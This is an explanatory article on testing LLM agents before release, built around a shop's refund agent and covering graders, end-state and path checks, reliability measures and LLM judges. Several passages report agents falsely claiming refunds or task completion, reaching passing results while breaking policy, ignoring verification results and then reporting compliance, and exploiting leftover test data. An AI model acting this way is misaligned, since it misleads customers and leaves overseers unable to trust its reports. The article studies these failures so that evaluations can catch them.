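# Deciding whether an LLM agent is ready for release: input-output tests and reliability measures

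## What a release gate for an agent has to decide

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) joined to software, called the harness, that lets it call tools and act over many steps. The model only produces text. The harness sends the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls it writes, returns the results and ends the run. Companies use such agents to repair code, search the web and answer customers, and new versions come out often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that five coding agents each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Before each release, someone has to decide whether the new version is good enough. A release gate is a check that the version must pass before it reaches users.

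Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, confirms who she is, reads the refund policy, issues the refund through a payment tool and replies. The shop has 100 test cases and two candidates, A and B, to replace the current version.

### What can differ between two versions

A gate has to test the whole agent because any part of it can change: the model, the prompt (the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model), the tools, the rest of the harness, or settings such as how long the model may reason or how many steps it may take. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluating a language model to examining an engine, and evaluating an agent to examining the car under various driving conditions.

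Studies disagree somewhat about how much the harness, meaning the parts around the model, matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran the same models in several harnesses on 63 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found smaller effects. They reran unchanged agents on 45 hard coding tasks, and the outcome flipped between pass and fail on a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness flipped about as many. On a larger set, eight of the twelve differences they measured between two harnesses were within 5 percentage points.

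But Liu and Han also found exceptions, including a 14-point lead for one harness with one model. Claude's net loss of 17 tasks out of 63 is also more than a 13% flip rate would usually produce, since flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. Most harness changes probably have little effect and a few have a large one, and a team can't count on knowing beforehand which kind it has made.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents on 156 cases about conduct rules. One model handled 93.6% of them correctly when the harness included a reviewer, and 82.1% when the agent could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. Another model's results hardly changed with the harness. Tools can matter as much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting the number of tools from 15 to 2 raised success from 80% to 100%. So a shop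 that moves its refund policy out of the prompt and into a search tool should treat the result as a new agent and run the gate again.

A team that uses another company's harness may not notice when an update changes the instructions or tool definitions that the harness sends to the model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compared successive releases of coding agents and found such changes in 544 of 1,867 updates (29%).

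### "Refunded" and a refund

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines terms that fit the refund agent with little change. A task is one test case, with a defined input, starting state and success criterion. In the refund example, these are the customer's message about the kettle, a database showing that she paid $40 nine days ago, and the requirement that exactly one refund of $40 exist at the end. A trial is one attempt by the agent at one task. The shop's 100 tasks form its suite. The trajectory is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and results, and the end state is what is true in the environment afterwards. A grader scores the trial and can be code, a person or a language model. A language model used as a grader is usually called an LLM judge.

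One task can have several graders. In Anthropic's sample refund task, code checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It also checks that the agent called the tools that verify identity, issue a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had fetched.

The end state needs its own grader because the agent's closing message is poor evidence of it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer $686 has been refunded to her card when the database has no record of the refund. Advani studied 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Such false claims made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, or roughly one in ten of all trials there, but 3%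 of failures in telecom tasks. The simulated customer in telecom tasks can check the outcome independently, which may explain the difference, though Advani studied only one such domain.

Newer agents also claim success when they have failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, 82% of Claude Code's failed runs and 71% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was done. A fresh judge, given only the final images that the agent had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. If the retail figures carry over to the shop, a gate that relies on the agent's own claims of success will pass nearly half of its failures.

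Checking the end state isn't enough either. An agent can enter the correct refund in the database after skipping the identity check, and only the trajectory will show that. It can also enter the refund but tell the customer that the shop refused it. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, therefore has separate checks for the state of the database, the report to the user and compliance with instructions.

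### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional test runs a refund function on an order and fails if the result is not 40.00. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain why this approach does not work for agents.

An agent can behave differently on the same input because language models choose their words partly at random. Turning that randomness down to zero doesn't make the agent fully repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding in computer arithmetic and the changing load on a provider's servers among the remaining causes of variation. A single run of the kettle task, whether it passes or fails, is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent can handle broken kettles.

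Many answers can also be acceptable. The agent may word its reply in different ways, or look up the policy before or after the order. A test that requires one wording or one sequence of steps will reject good work. Even checks on the database can do this. The coded checks in *MultiVerse* wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts before its developers corrected them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. The airline might not have called that a success, so someone has to decide what counts as success before a grader can check for it.

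Agents also take actions as they work. An agent might refund the wrong order, notice, refund the right one and send a good reply, but the shop would still have lost the money from the first refund. Huo and colleagues point out that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. The tests therefore need a copy of the shop's systems, reset before every trial, so that a mistaken refund loses no real money. They also need graders that check for changes nobody asked for as well as the one the customer wanted.

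Ordinary tests are still useful for the harness code, but they miss this kind of problem. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used the same model to run 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The project's existing automated checks had caught none of the concrete drops in quality that the researchers documented. Later releases also used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, but did not fix significantly more bugs.

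### Two ways to test a candidate

An input-output test fixes the input and grades the answer or the end state, usually without regard to how the agent got there. The shop runs its 100 tasks, computes the accuracy (the average success rate over the tasks) and compares it with a threshold or with the accuracy of the version in use. The second comparison is meant to catch regressions, which are things the new version does worse than the old one. The method is fairly cheap to run, and its result is easy to explain to a manager. A small set of tasks is enough to start with, and Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from real failures.

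The other method measures reliability as well as accuracy. Testers run the same tasks several times, reword the requests, change the interfaces, make tools fail, ask the agent how confident it is and search the trajectories for broken rules. Suppose A and B each pass 90 of the 100 tasks. A fails the same ten every time, all of them orders paid for partly with gift cards. B fails a different ten on every run. Their accuracy is identical, but the shop can send gift-card orders to its staff and use A for the rest, whereas B might fail on any customer's order. This method needs more trials. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which for this suite would mean 500 trials before testers reword any requests or break any tools.

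The second method builds on the first. Both rely on the same tasks and graders, so a wrong answer key spoils both.

### Where the four reliability axes come from

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their framework from fields where failures can kill people. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control (such as running chemical plants) and found the same four concerns recurring under different names.

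Consistency is how closely repeated trials of the same task match in result, path and cost. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, similarly requires deterministic behaviour. Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when wording, interfaces or infrastructure change. Earlier examples of this idea include tests of aircraft equipment under vibration, lightning and extreme temperatures, and a car-industry standard for cases where sensors give a vehicle misleading information although every component works as designed. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Nuclear engineers model the ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is, and many safety systems switch to a restricted mode when uncertainty grows too large. Safety here is how rarely the agent breaks operating constraints and how little harm results when it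 does. It excludes deliberate attacks on the agent and wider questions about its values. In process control, the rigour required of a system depends on the damage that a failure could do.

These engineering standards only partly carry over to agents. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Aviation can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because the industry has settled what a catastrophic failure is and under what conditions to count it. Rabanser and colleagues concede that for agents nobody has yet defined what counts as a failure, what mix of requests to expect or which operating conditions apply, and they offer their measures as a working version. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which the same researchers address the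 US standards agency, goes further and calls the agreement between industries strong evidence that the four axes are fundamental. That may be right, but the agreement could partly reflect how the researchers themselves did the sorting. The standards give the shop four questions that accuracy doesn't answer, but the shop will have to find its own thresholds for refunds.

### The two errors and what they cost

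Whichever method the shop uses, it can mistakenly release a bad version or hold back a good one. A version is bad if it is worse than the one in use or below the minimum the shop can accept. A stricter threshold means fewer bad releases but more good versions held back, and only better evidence reduces both mistakes. The harm from holding back a good version is easy to overlook, because customers don't complain about an agent they never used. But if B would settle five more requests in every hundred, a shop with 1,000 requests a day leaves 50 more requests unsettled each day it waits.

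Some gates have a third outcome. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a gate that returns deploy, block or manual review, with manual review used when results are inconclusive or the test suite exercises too little of the agent. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one that returns promote, hold or rollback based on five measures. A person doing manual review can still make either of the two errors.

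The balance between the errors depends on who acts on the agent's output. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the candidate is bad, R the loss from releasing a bad version and H the loss from holding back a good one. The expected loss is p × R if the shop releases the candidate and (1 − p) × H if it holds it back, so the shop should release when p is below H / (H + R). If a clerk approves every refund before it is paid, and a bad release does three times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the limit for p is 25%. If the agent pays refunds without approval and a bad release does nineteen times as much harm, the limit is 5%. A 10% chance that the candidate is bad would therefore justify release only with the clerk's approval step in place.

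Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction without the arithmetic. Coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews their suggestions. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Companies seem to have acted on this distinction. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), that paper found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

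How well the clerk protects the shop depends on what she checks and when. If she checks the order and the amount before the refund goes out, most of the agent's mistakes only take up a little of her time. If she only skims the closing messages afterwards, she is relying on text that is itself wrong in many of the failures, so the shop should set its gate as it would for an agent that works alone.

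## How an input-output test pipeline works

To make the kettle refund part of a release gate, the shop turns it into a task, defines success, resets a test copy of its systems, runs the agent and grades the trial. It then averages the grades over the suite and compares the average with a threshold to decide whether to release the new version. Ready-made software exists for most of this, but Anthropic warns that it is only as good as the tasks a team runs through it.

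### Choosing and writing the tasks

Good tasks can come from the bug tracker, the support queue, and the checks that developers already do by hand. For example, a customer might complain that the agent promised her $40 for a broken kettle and never paid it. The shop can turn this into a task by copying her message and order and changing the names. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks, which is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that show up even in a small sample. Changes to a mature agent have smaller effects, so it may need a larger and harder suite.

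The next step is to write a success criterion precise enough that two people who know the refund policy would reach the same verdict on a trial without consulting each other. For example, the shop could require that the refunds table have one new row, for this order, for $40, to the card the customer paid with; that nothing else change except the status of her ticket; and that the reply state the amount. "The customer is satisfied" would be too vague. The agent's instructions have to cover everything the grader checks. If the policy doesn't say that refunds go to the original card, an agent that offers store credit will fail because of the shop's omission.

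Then someone solves the task, for example with a short script that makes the right tool calls, and runs the graders on this reference solution. If the graders reject it, the task or a grader is wrong. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) automated this check for a benchmark of telephone support. Each task has functions that create a problem (switching on airplane mode, say), functions that solve it, and assertions about the final state. Their software confirms that the task stays unsolved until every part of the solution has run, and that the assertions then hold. They combined 15 groups of small problems into 2,285 tasks that they could verify this way.

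An agent that refunds everybody would pass a suite that contains only deserved refunds. Anthropic had the same problem with web search in its Claude app. Testing only whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The shop can add tasks in which a customer wants a refund for a kettle bought 14 months ago, a stranger cannot answer the identity questions, or a customer only wants to know how refunds work. In each case, the refunds table should stay unchanged. But a crashed agent also leaves the table unchanged, so these tasks need a check on the reply too.

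### Resetting the shop and running the agent

Before each trial, the test software restores the database to the same starting state, with the $40 order in it and no refund. Without the reset, the agent in the second trial would find the refund from the first and might correctly refuse to pay again. Leftover data can also help an agent, as when Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course page about testing coding agents, describes a related precaution. Each task gets a fresh copy of the code with the folder of tests deleted, so that the agent can't find the checks on its own work.

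The kettle customer has to answer the agent's questions, so a second language model plays her. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) give this simulated customer an opening message and further facts that it reveals only if the agent asks.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes, and these cause some of the failed trials. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in an older set of retail tasks, including 12% critical errors. The rates were 16% and 6% in their telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer has tools and a simulated phone that limit what it can plausibly do.

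### Comparing databases

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple way to grade such conversations. The benchmark, from the customer-service company Sierra, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to be told both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the right outcome is to return the bottle, which saves her more.

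The score is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can word its messages in any way and read any records in any order.

Comparing the whole database also catches unwanted changes, such as a second refund. But it requires every task to have exactly one correct outcome. If a task doesn't specify the payment method, the simulated customer may choose different cards on different runs, and a correct agent will sometimes fail. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, and they rewrote the simulated customers' instructions until they could find no more.

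The telephone tasks of *τ²-Bench* rely on assertions alone. Assertions suit problems with several acceptable solutions, but an assertion that the phone is connected passes even if the agent also changed the customer's price plan by mistake. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, adds a banking domain with 698 policy and product documents. A task still counts as solved only if the agent updated the database correctly.

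Li, Ko and colleagues combine the two approaches. For a partial refund, their checks require the right order status, the right refund and no change to any unrelated customer or item. They multiply the results:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each check c is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. V is the product of the checks, so a trial passes (V = 1) only if every condition holds. For example, an agent that refunds the kettle correctly, refunds it a second time and states the right amount scores 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

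Anthropic also recommends partial credit, since an agent that verifies the customer but can't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see progress. In a release test, however, it would let a polite and accurate reply make up for a payment to the wrong person, so the shop should base its decision on the product of the scores, which is zero if any score is zero.

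### From grades to a blocked build

If 92 of the shop's 100 trials pass, the accuracy is 92%, and a threshold of 90% lets the version through. Software teams can enforce this threshold with a system they already have, continuous integration (CI), which runs a set of automated checks whenever a developer proposes a change. Each check ends with an exit code that the next program reads, where 0 means success and any other number means failure. If a test suite ends with a 1, it can block a change to the refund prompt, just as a failed software test blocks a change to the code.

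Google's Agents CLI, a command-line tool for building and deploying agents, has worked this way since version 1.13.0 (Secchi, 2026, *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI*). The developer supplies a set of prompts and the lowest acceptable mean score for each metric (4 out of 5 in Secchi's example). The command `agents-cli eval run` runs the agent on the prompts, scores the results, lists the metrics and cases that failed, and prints either "RESULT: PASS" or "RESULT: FAIL". It then exits with code 0 for a pass, which allows the change to be merged, or code 1 for a failure, which blocks it.

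Other tools work in much the same way. Strands Agents' *Command-line interface* shows a gate with a threshold of 0.85. It also lists separate exit codes for a failed evaluation, bad input and an unexpected error, so that a team doesn't mistake a crashed test run for a bad agent.

A threshold on the mean score can hide bad failures. If 80 of the shop's tasks score 5 and 20 score 1, the mean is 4.2 and the build passes, though one customer in five got terrible service. Requiring every task to pass can instead block a good agent. Anthropic's course uses that rule but allows a lower threshold for suites of 20 to 50 tasks. The exception makes sense because an agent that passes each of 30 tasks 99% of the time will pass all 30 in only 74% of runs, so the strict rule would block it about one time in four.

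### Suites for new abilities and suites for regressions

The right threshold depends on what the suite is for. Suppose the current agent can't reliably split a refund between a gift card and a credit card. The shop writes 20 such tasks, and the agent passes three. A suite for a new ability should start with a low pass rate like this, so developers have something to improve. Requiring a 90% pass rate on this suite would block every release until the agent improved.

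A regression suite tests what the agent already does, and its pass rate should be close to 100%. When later versions of the refund agent pass 19 or 20 of the gift-card tasks every time, the shop can move those tasks into the regression suite. Anthropic calls this step graduation. After that, a fall to 16 is a reason to stop a release. The kettle task, which started as a failure in production, also moves into the regression suite after the fix and stays there.

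Combining the two kinds of task in one average can hide regressions. Suppose the shop has 80 regression tasks and the 20 gift-card tasks, and the current version passes all of the former and three of the latter. A candidate passes nine gift-card tasks but fails five regression tasks. Its accuracy rises from 83% to 84%, so a gate based only on the total would approve it even though it can no longer do five things customers rely on.

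A test suite that every version passes can still detect regressions, but it can't show improvement. According to Anthropic, Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-step coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Teams need to keep writing harder tasks as agents come to pass the old ones consistently.

### Grading the result or the path

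An agent can skip an identity check and still record the correct refund in the database, so a test that grades only the final database state would miss the skipped check. People who build these tests disagree about whether to grade the agent's steps as well.

Anthropic advises against checking for an exact sequence of tool calls. It found such tests too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers had not thought of. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) likewise found several valid paths for requests to which an existing dataset had assigned only one. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), 15.5% of the 4,651 tool effects that the tasks require can come from two or more interchangeable tools. If those effects were spread at random across the tasks, more than half of the tasks with five required effects would include at least one of them.

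One reason to grade the steps an agent takes is that it can break policy and still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an agent could do this by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Several groups have since measured how often agents succeed while breaking procedure.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each *τ-bench* task. An LLM judge checked whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to do, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. They counted a success as corrupt if it failed any of these checks. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 76–78% of Mistral's. On retail tasks, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi (68% versus 61%), but less often when corrupt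 successes were excluded (16% versus 27%).

Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Many had little to do with skipped steps. Misstated rules or data made up between 35% and 65% of the violations, depending on the model, and actions that broke policy made up between 24% and 35%. A grader that compares the agent's messages with the policy and the database would catch more of these violations than one that checks only tool calls. The scoring gives one wrong sentence the same weight as a forbidden refund, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

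The gap is larger in regulated work. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other fields, and turns regulations into 53 checkable rules. For example, a bank that wants written confirmation of a disputed payment must tell the customer so and give her the address. Seven models attempted each task. They reached the right end state in 69% of the 840 trials, but broke a rule in four out of five of those, so only 14% of all trials reached the right end state while following the rules.

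That result depends heavily on the rules, because any violation, however minor, failed the trial. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit customers' requests itself, instead of having the software submit them after the customer confirmed. The share of fully correct trials fell from 21% to under 1%. When they regraded the same trials without the rules about submission, the share was 18%. The models tested were also older than GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers used as a second judge. So the 80% figure is a poor guide to how many of the shop's refunds would break its policy, but it is good evidence that a database check alone can miss most violations when much of the procedure consists of telling customers things.

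*PolicyGuide* (2026) measures something closer to the skipped identity check. It counts near misses, which are changes an agent made in a successful trial without first looking up something the policy required it to check. For a standard agent, near misses were 25% of the changes in airline trials and 48% in retail trials. The agent passed these trials because the orders happened to qualify, and it could also give a refund to a customer whose order doesn't.

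Some faults on the path matter less, such as an invalid tool call. Often the call just returns an error and the agent tries again, which takes time but doesn't hurt the customer. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues used code to check whether each tool call was valid when the agent made it, without requiring any particular path. On 200 function-calling tasks, a GPT-5.4 agent working from an unchecked plan succeeded 94% of the time, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls, so at least half of its successes included an invalid call. Checking the plan before the agent acted on it raised the share of runs without invalid calls to 94%.

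Path checks also miss errors. In an example from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), an agent made all the required calls, in order and with the right arguments, and correctly told a customer that she had earned 155 loyalty points. But it had run the checkout twice, so her balance was 310. Only the database check caught this. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) describes agents that carry out a required verification, act against its result, and then report that they followed the rules. A grader that checks only that the agent called the identity tool would pass an agent that ignored the result.

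To see how the checks work together, suppose the exact sequence for the kettle task is to look up the order, confirm the customer's identity, read the policy and issue the refund.

| What the agent does | End state is correct | Exact sequence | Identity confirmed before refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reads the policy first, then does the rest | Pass | Fail | Pass |
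| Refunds without confirming identity | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Follows the sequence, then refunds again | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Checking the end state and the identity rule together gives the right verdict all four times. Checking for the exact sequence wrongly fails the agent that read the policy first.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Anthropic objects to requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, but its sample refund task requires a call to the identity tool. Google's documentation for an earlier version of Agents CLI pairs a score for the tool calls with a score for the final reply. *DynamicMCPBench* specifies the effects that a task needs, the few orderings that matter and the events that must not happen, and leaves everything else to the agent. This compromise seems right for the shop, whose tests would grade the end state and check the path only where the policy requires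 or forbids a step.

Someone who knows the business has to write those rules. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches a product catalogue before opening the right entry, although its instructions permit only opening the entry. The owner of the process decides whether the harmless extra search counts as a failure. *EVA-Bench* (2026) has useful wording for refunds. If the policy requires confirmation, the customer has to give it before the refund, and a summary afterwards does not count. It also tells the judge not to require disclosures that the policy does not.

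The shop can make some skipped steps visible in the end state, for example by having the identity tool write a record to the database. *Veritas* (2026) demonstrates this by taking a correct run of a banking task from the *τ²-Bench* family and removing the call that logs the identity check, along with its result. The conversation still showed the agent asking for the customer's details, but the official grader rejected the run because the database had no record of a verification.

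The shop can also test the identity check with the stranger who can't answer the identity questions. An agent that habitually skips the check, or runs it and ignores the result, will pay him, and the refund will appear in the database. The log alone would miss the second failure because it would look fine. Required disclosures don't appear in the database, so the shop still needs a grader that reads the conversation to check for them.

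### What one trial per task can show

In the *τ-bench* runs by Cao and colleagues, a trial took between 26 and 147 seconds on average, depending on the model and the domain, and used between 67,000 and 89,000 tokens. At GPT-5's average of 124 seconds on retail tasks, the shop could run its 100 tasks eight at a time in about 26 minutes, which is fast enough to test every serious change to the prompt. The tests put no customers at risk. Because the starting state is always the same, a developer can rerun a failed task under the same conditions and read the trajectory to find the first mistake. If all the failures involve gift cards, she can start by checking how the agent handles them.

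However, an agent may behave differently when a test is repeated under the same conditions. In the tests by Li, Ko and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials across 507 business tasks, but passed all 20 trials on only 47.5% of the tasks. Running each task once is enough to estimate the average success rate on a large suite, but it doesn't show which tasks the agent passes reliably. Version A, with its gift-card failures, and the unpredictable version B would both score 90%. If the new version fails a task that the old one passed, the cause may be a regression or chance.

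A fixed environment also leaves out much of what happens in a real shop. Each request has one wording, the tools work, and the simulated customer usually cooperates. The grades show whether the agent was right, but not whether it could have recognised its own mistakes and asked for help. The suite contains only problems that someone has seen or imagined. For example, if the payment service issues a refund and then times out, an agent that tries again may refund the kettle twice. The shop's 100 tasks will reveal this only if someone has written one in which the service fails.

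## How graders go wrong and how to correct for it

### Faulty answer keys and checks

All of these tests depend on graders, and graders are often wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so no agent could reproduce the expected result exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. It doesn't say how much each change contributed, so grader errors may not account for the whole 53-point increase.

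A faulty answer key often hurts one version of an agent more than another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that some tasks in one of its benchmarks had instructions to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. This penalised models that followed the instructions and rewarded models that ignored them. Suppose the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 60 but forgets to update one answer key. A new version that correctly refunds a 45-day-old kettle will fail the task. The old version, which still refuses, will pass, so the gate will show a regression.

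Faulty keys also distort measures other than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* from their main analysis because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set for all agents, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them. Predictability improved most. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident.

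The gain in safety is harder to explain, because an LLM judge scored safety from the trajectories. Perhaps ambiguous tasks lead agents to break more rules. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which makes sense. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the same right answer five times is marked wrong five times, but it is still consistent. A wrong key also lowers accuracy both before and after a change in wording, so it may have little effect on robustness.

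Careful human review doesn't remove all such errors. *BIRD*, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found many errors in a subset of it. The paper also describes a software agent that detected more of these errors than human experts had in earlier work. People still decide whether to accept the agent's reports, and they make the corrections themselves.

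Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. It also recommends reading trajectories regularly to see whether failures seem fair. The shop should read some passing trajectories too. Developers have a reason to investigate failures, so a check that is too lenient will probably go unnoticed longer than one that is too strict.

### What an LLM judge does

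Code can compare a refund with a database, but it can't easily check whether a reply explained the refund policy correctly. To grade the explanation, the shop can send an LLM judge the task, some or all of the trajectory, and a rubric (a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them). The judge returns a verdict or a number that the test software can read.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, uses a rubric that casts the judge as an operations supervisor who must decide whether a customer-service agent is safe to release. The judge scores the agent from 1 to 7, giving most weight to whether it followed policy, then to whether it resolved the task, and least to efficiency and professionalism. An agent that skipped the identity check or changed the database without the customer's confirmation must score low, even if it was polite.

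Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. It also recommends checking the judges' grades closely against those of human experts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures agreement using accuracy, Cohen's kappa and Spearman's rank correlation.

Accuracy, here the share of trials on which the judge gives the correct grade, can be misleading when most trials succeed. Suppose people grade 200 of the shop's trials and find 180 successes and 20 failures. A judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

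κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for the judge that passes everything and 1 for a perfect judge. A judge that passes 95% of successes (171 of 180) and 30% of failures (6 of 20) agrees with people on 185 trials, or 92.5%, and has a kappa of 0.61. Its plain agreement is only 2.5 points higher than that of the judge that passes everything, even though it catches 14 of the 20 failures.

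Spearman's correlation suits scores on a scale and measures how closely the judge's ranking of the trials matches the human graders' ranking. A judge that scores every trial one point too high can still have a perfect correlation, so this measure can't show whether a threshold of, say, 5 out of 7 is in the right place.

A judge that agrees with people on typical trials may still miss a subtle violation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using software from the research organisation RAND. The software edits an agent's transcript so that it breaks a rule or stops breaking one, and a person reviews the edits. Each judge graded 16 good transcripts and 16 bad ones, which broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 15 good transcripts but also 5 bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter, passing 12 good and 2 bad. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each passed 15 good and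 2 bad, and Llama cost less than a tenth as much.

These transcripts came from a benchmark of harmful requests, and newer judges may do better. The samples are also small, so a judge that passes 5 of 16 bad transcripts could plausibly have an underlying false-pass rate anywhere from 11% to 59%.

Dev and colleagues also have weaker evidence for their conclusion that formatting changes, such as extra blank lines, disrupt judges' grading more than paraphrasing does. On student essays, judges matched the expected grade 35% to 53% of the time after three kinds of formatting change, but they averaged only 38% on repeated copies of the same essays, so much of the error was present without any change in formatting.

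### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

A judge can also agree closely with people who are answering the wrong question. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers and rate the customer's experience. The raters saw only what a customer would see and didn't know whether the task had succeeded. Some of the agents had been deliberately impaired, for example by being cut off after a few steps.

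The readers rated 40 conversations as satisfying (5 or more out of 7), but the agent had failed the task in 23 of them. That is 57.5%, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample, so a satisfying rating was no help in predicting whether the agent had done the job. Two LLM judges reproduced the human ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.85, so a team that validated either judge against customer satisfaction would have thought the judge was good.

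In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small, purple v-neck. The agent told him both changes were complete, and he left satisfied, but the agent had never modified one of the orders. The human readers gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. An LLM judge playing a shopper gave it 7. The judge with the supervisor's rubric also gave it 7, even though that judge could see the tool calls.

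The supervisor's rubric usually worked better than that. Bodhwani and colleagues ran 14 models in 25 configurations on retail and airline tasks, producing about 3,700 conversations, and determined success mainly by checking the database. Of the 1,460 conversations that the judge accepted, 292 (20%) had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. A judge that saw only the spoken messages could not tell successes from failures. But the supervisor's rubric did much worse on the 150 conversations that people had rated. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 63 of these, of which 30 (48%) had failed, compared with 57% of all 150. The shop can't assume that a judge's error rate on one group of agents will hold for another.

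The judge was good at telling strong agents from weak ones. Its ranking of the 25 configurations had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. But when two configurations differed by less than 10 percentage points, it preferred the worse one in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). Averaging four judges gave the same error rate, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Some of the 31% probably reflects chance in the measured success rates, which had standard errors of about 3 to 4 points for most of the stronger agents. Close pairs are still the ones that matter to the shop, because candidates A and B are likely to be close. Refusing to rank pairs whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise cut the error rate to 15%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

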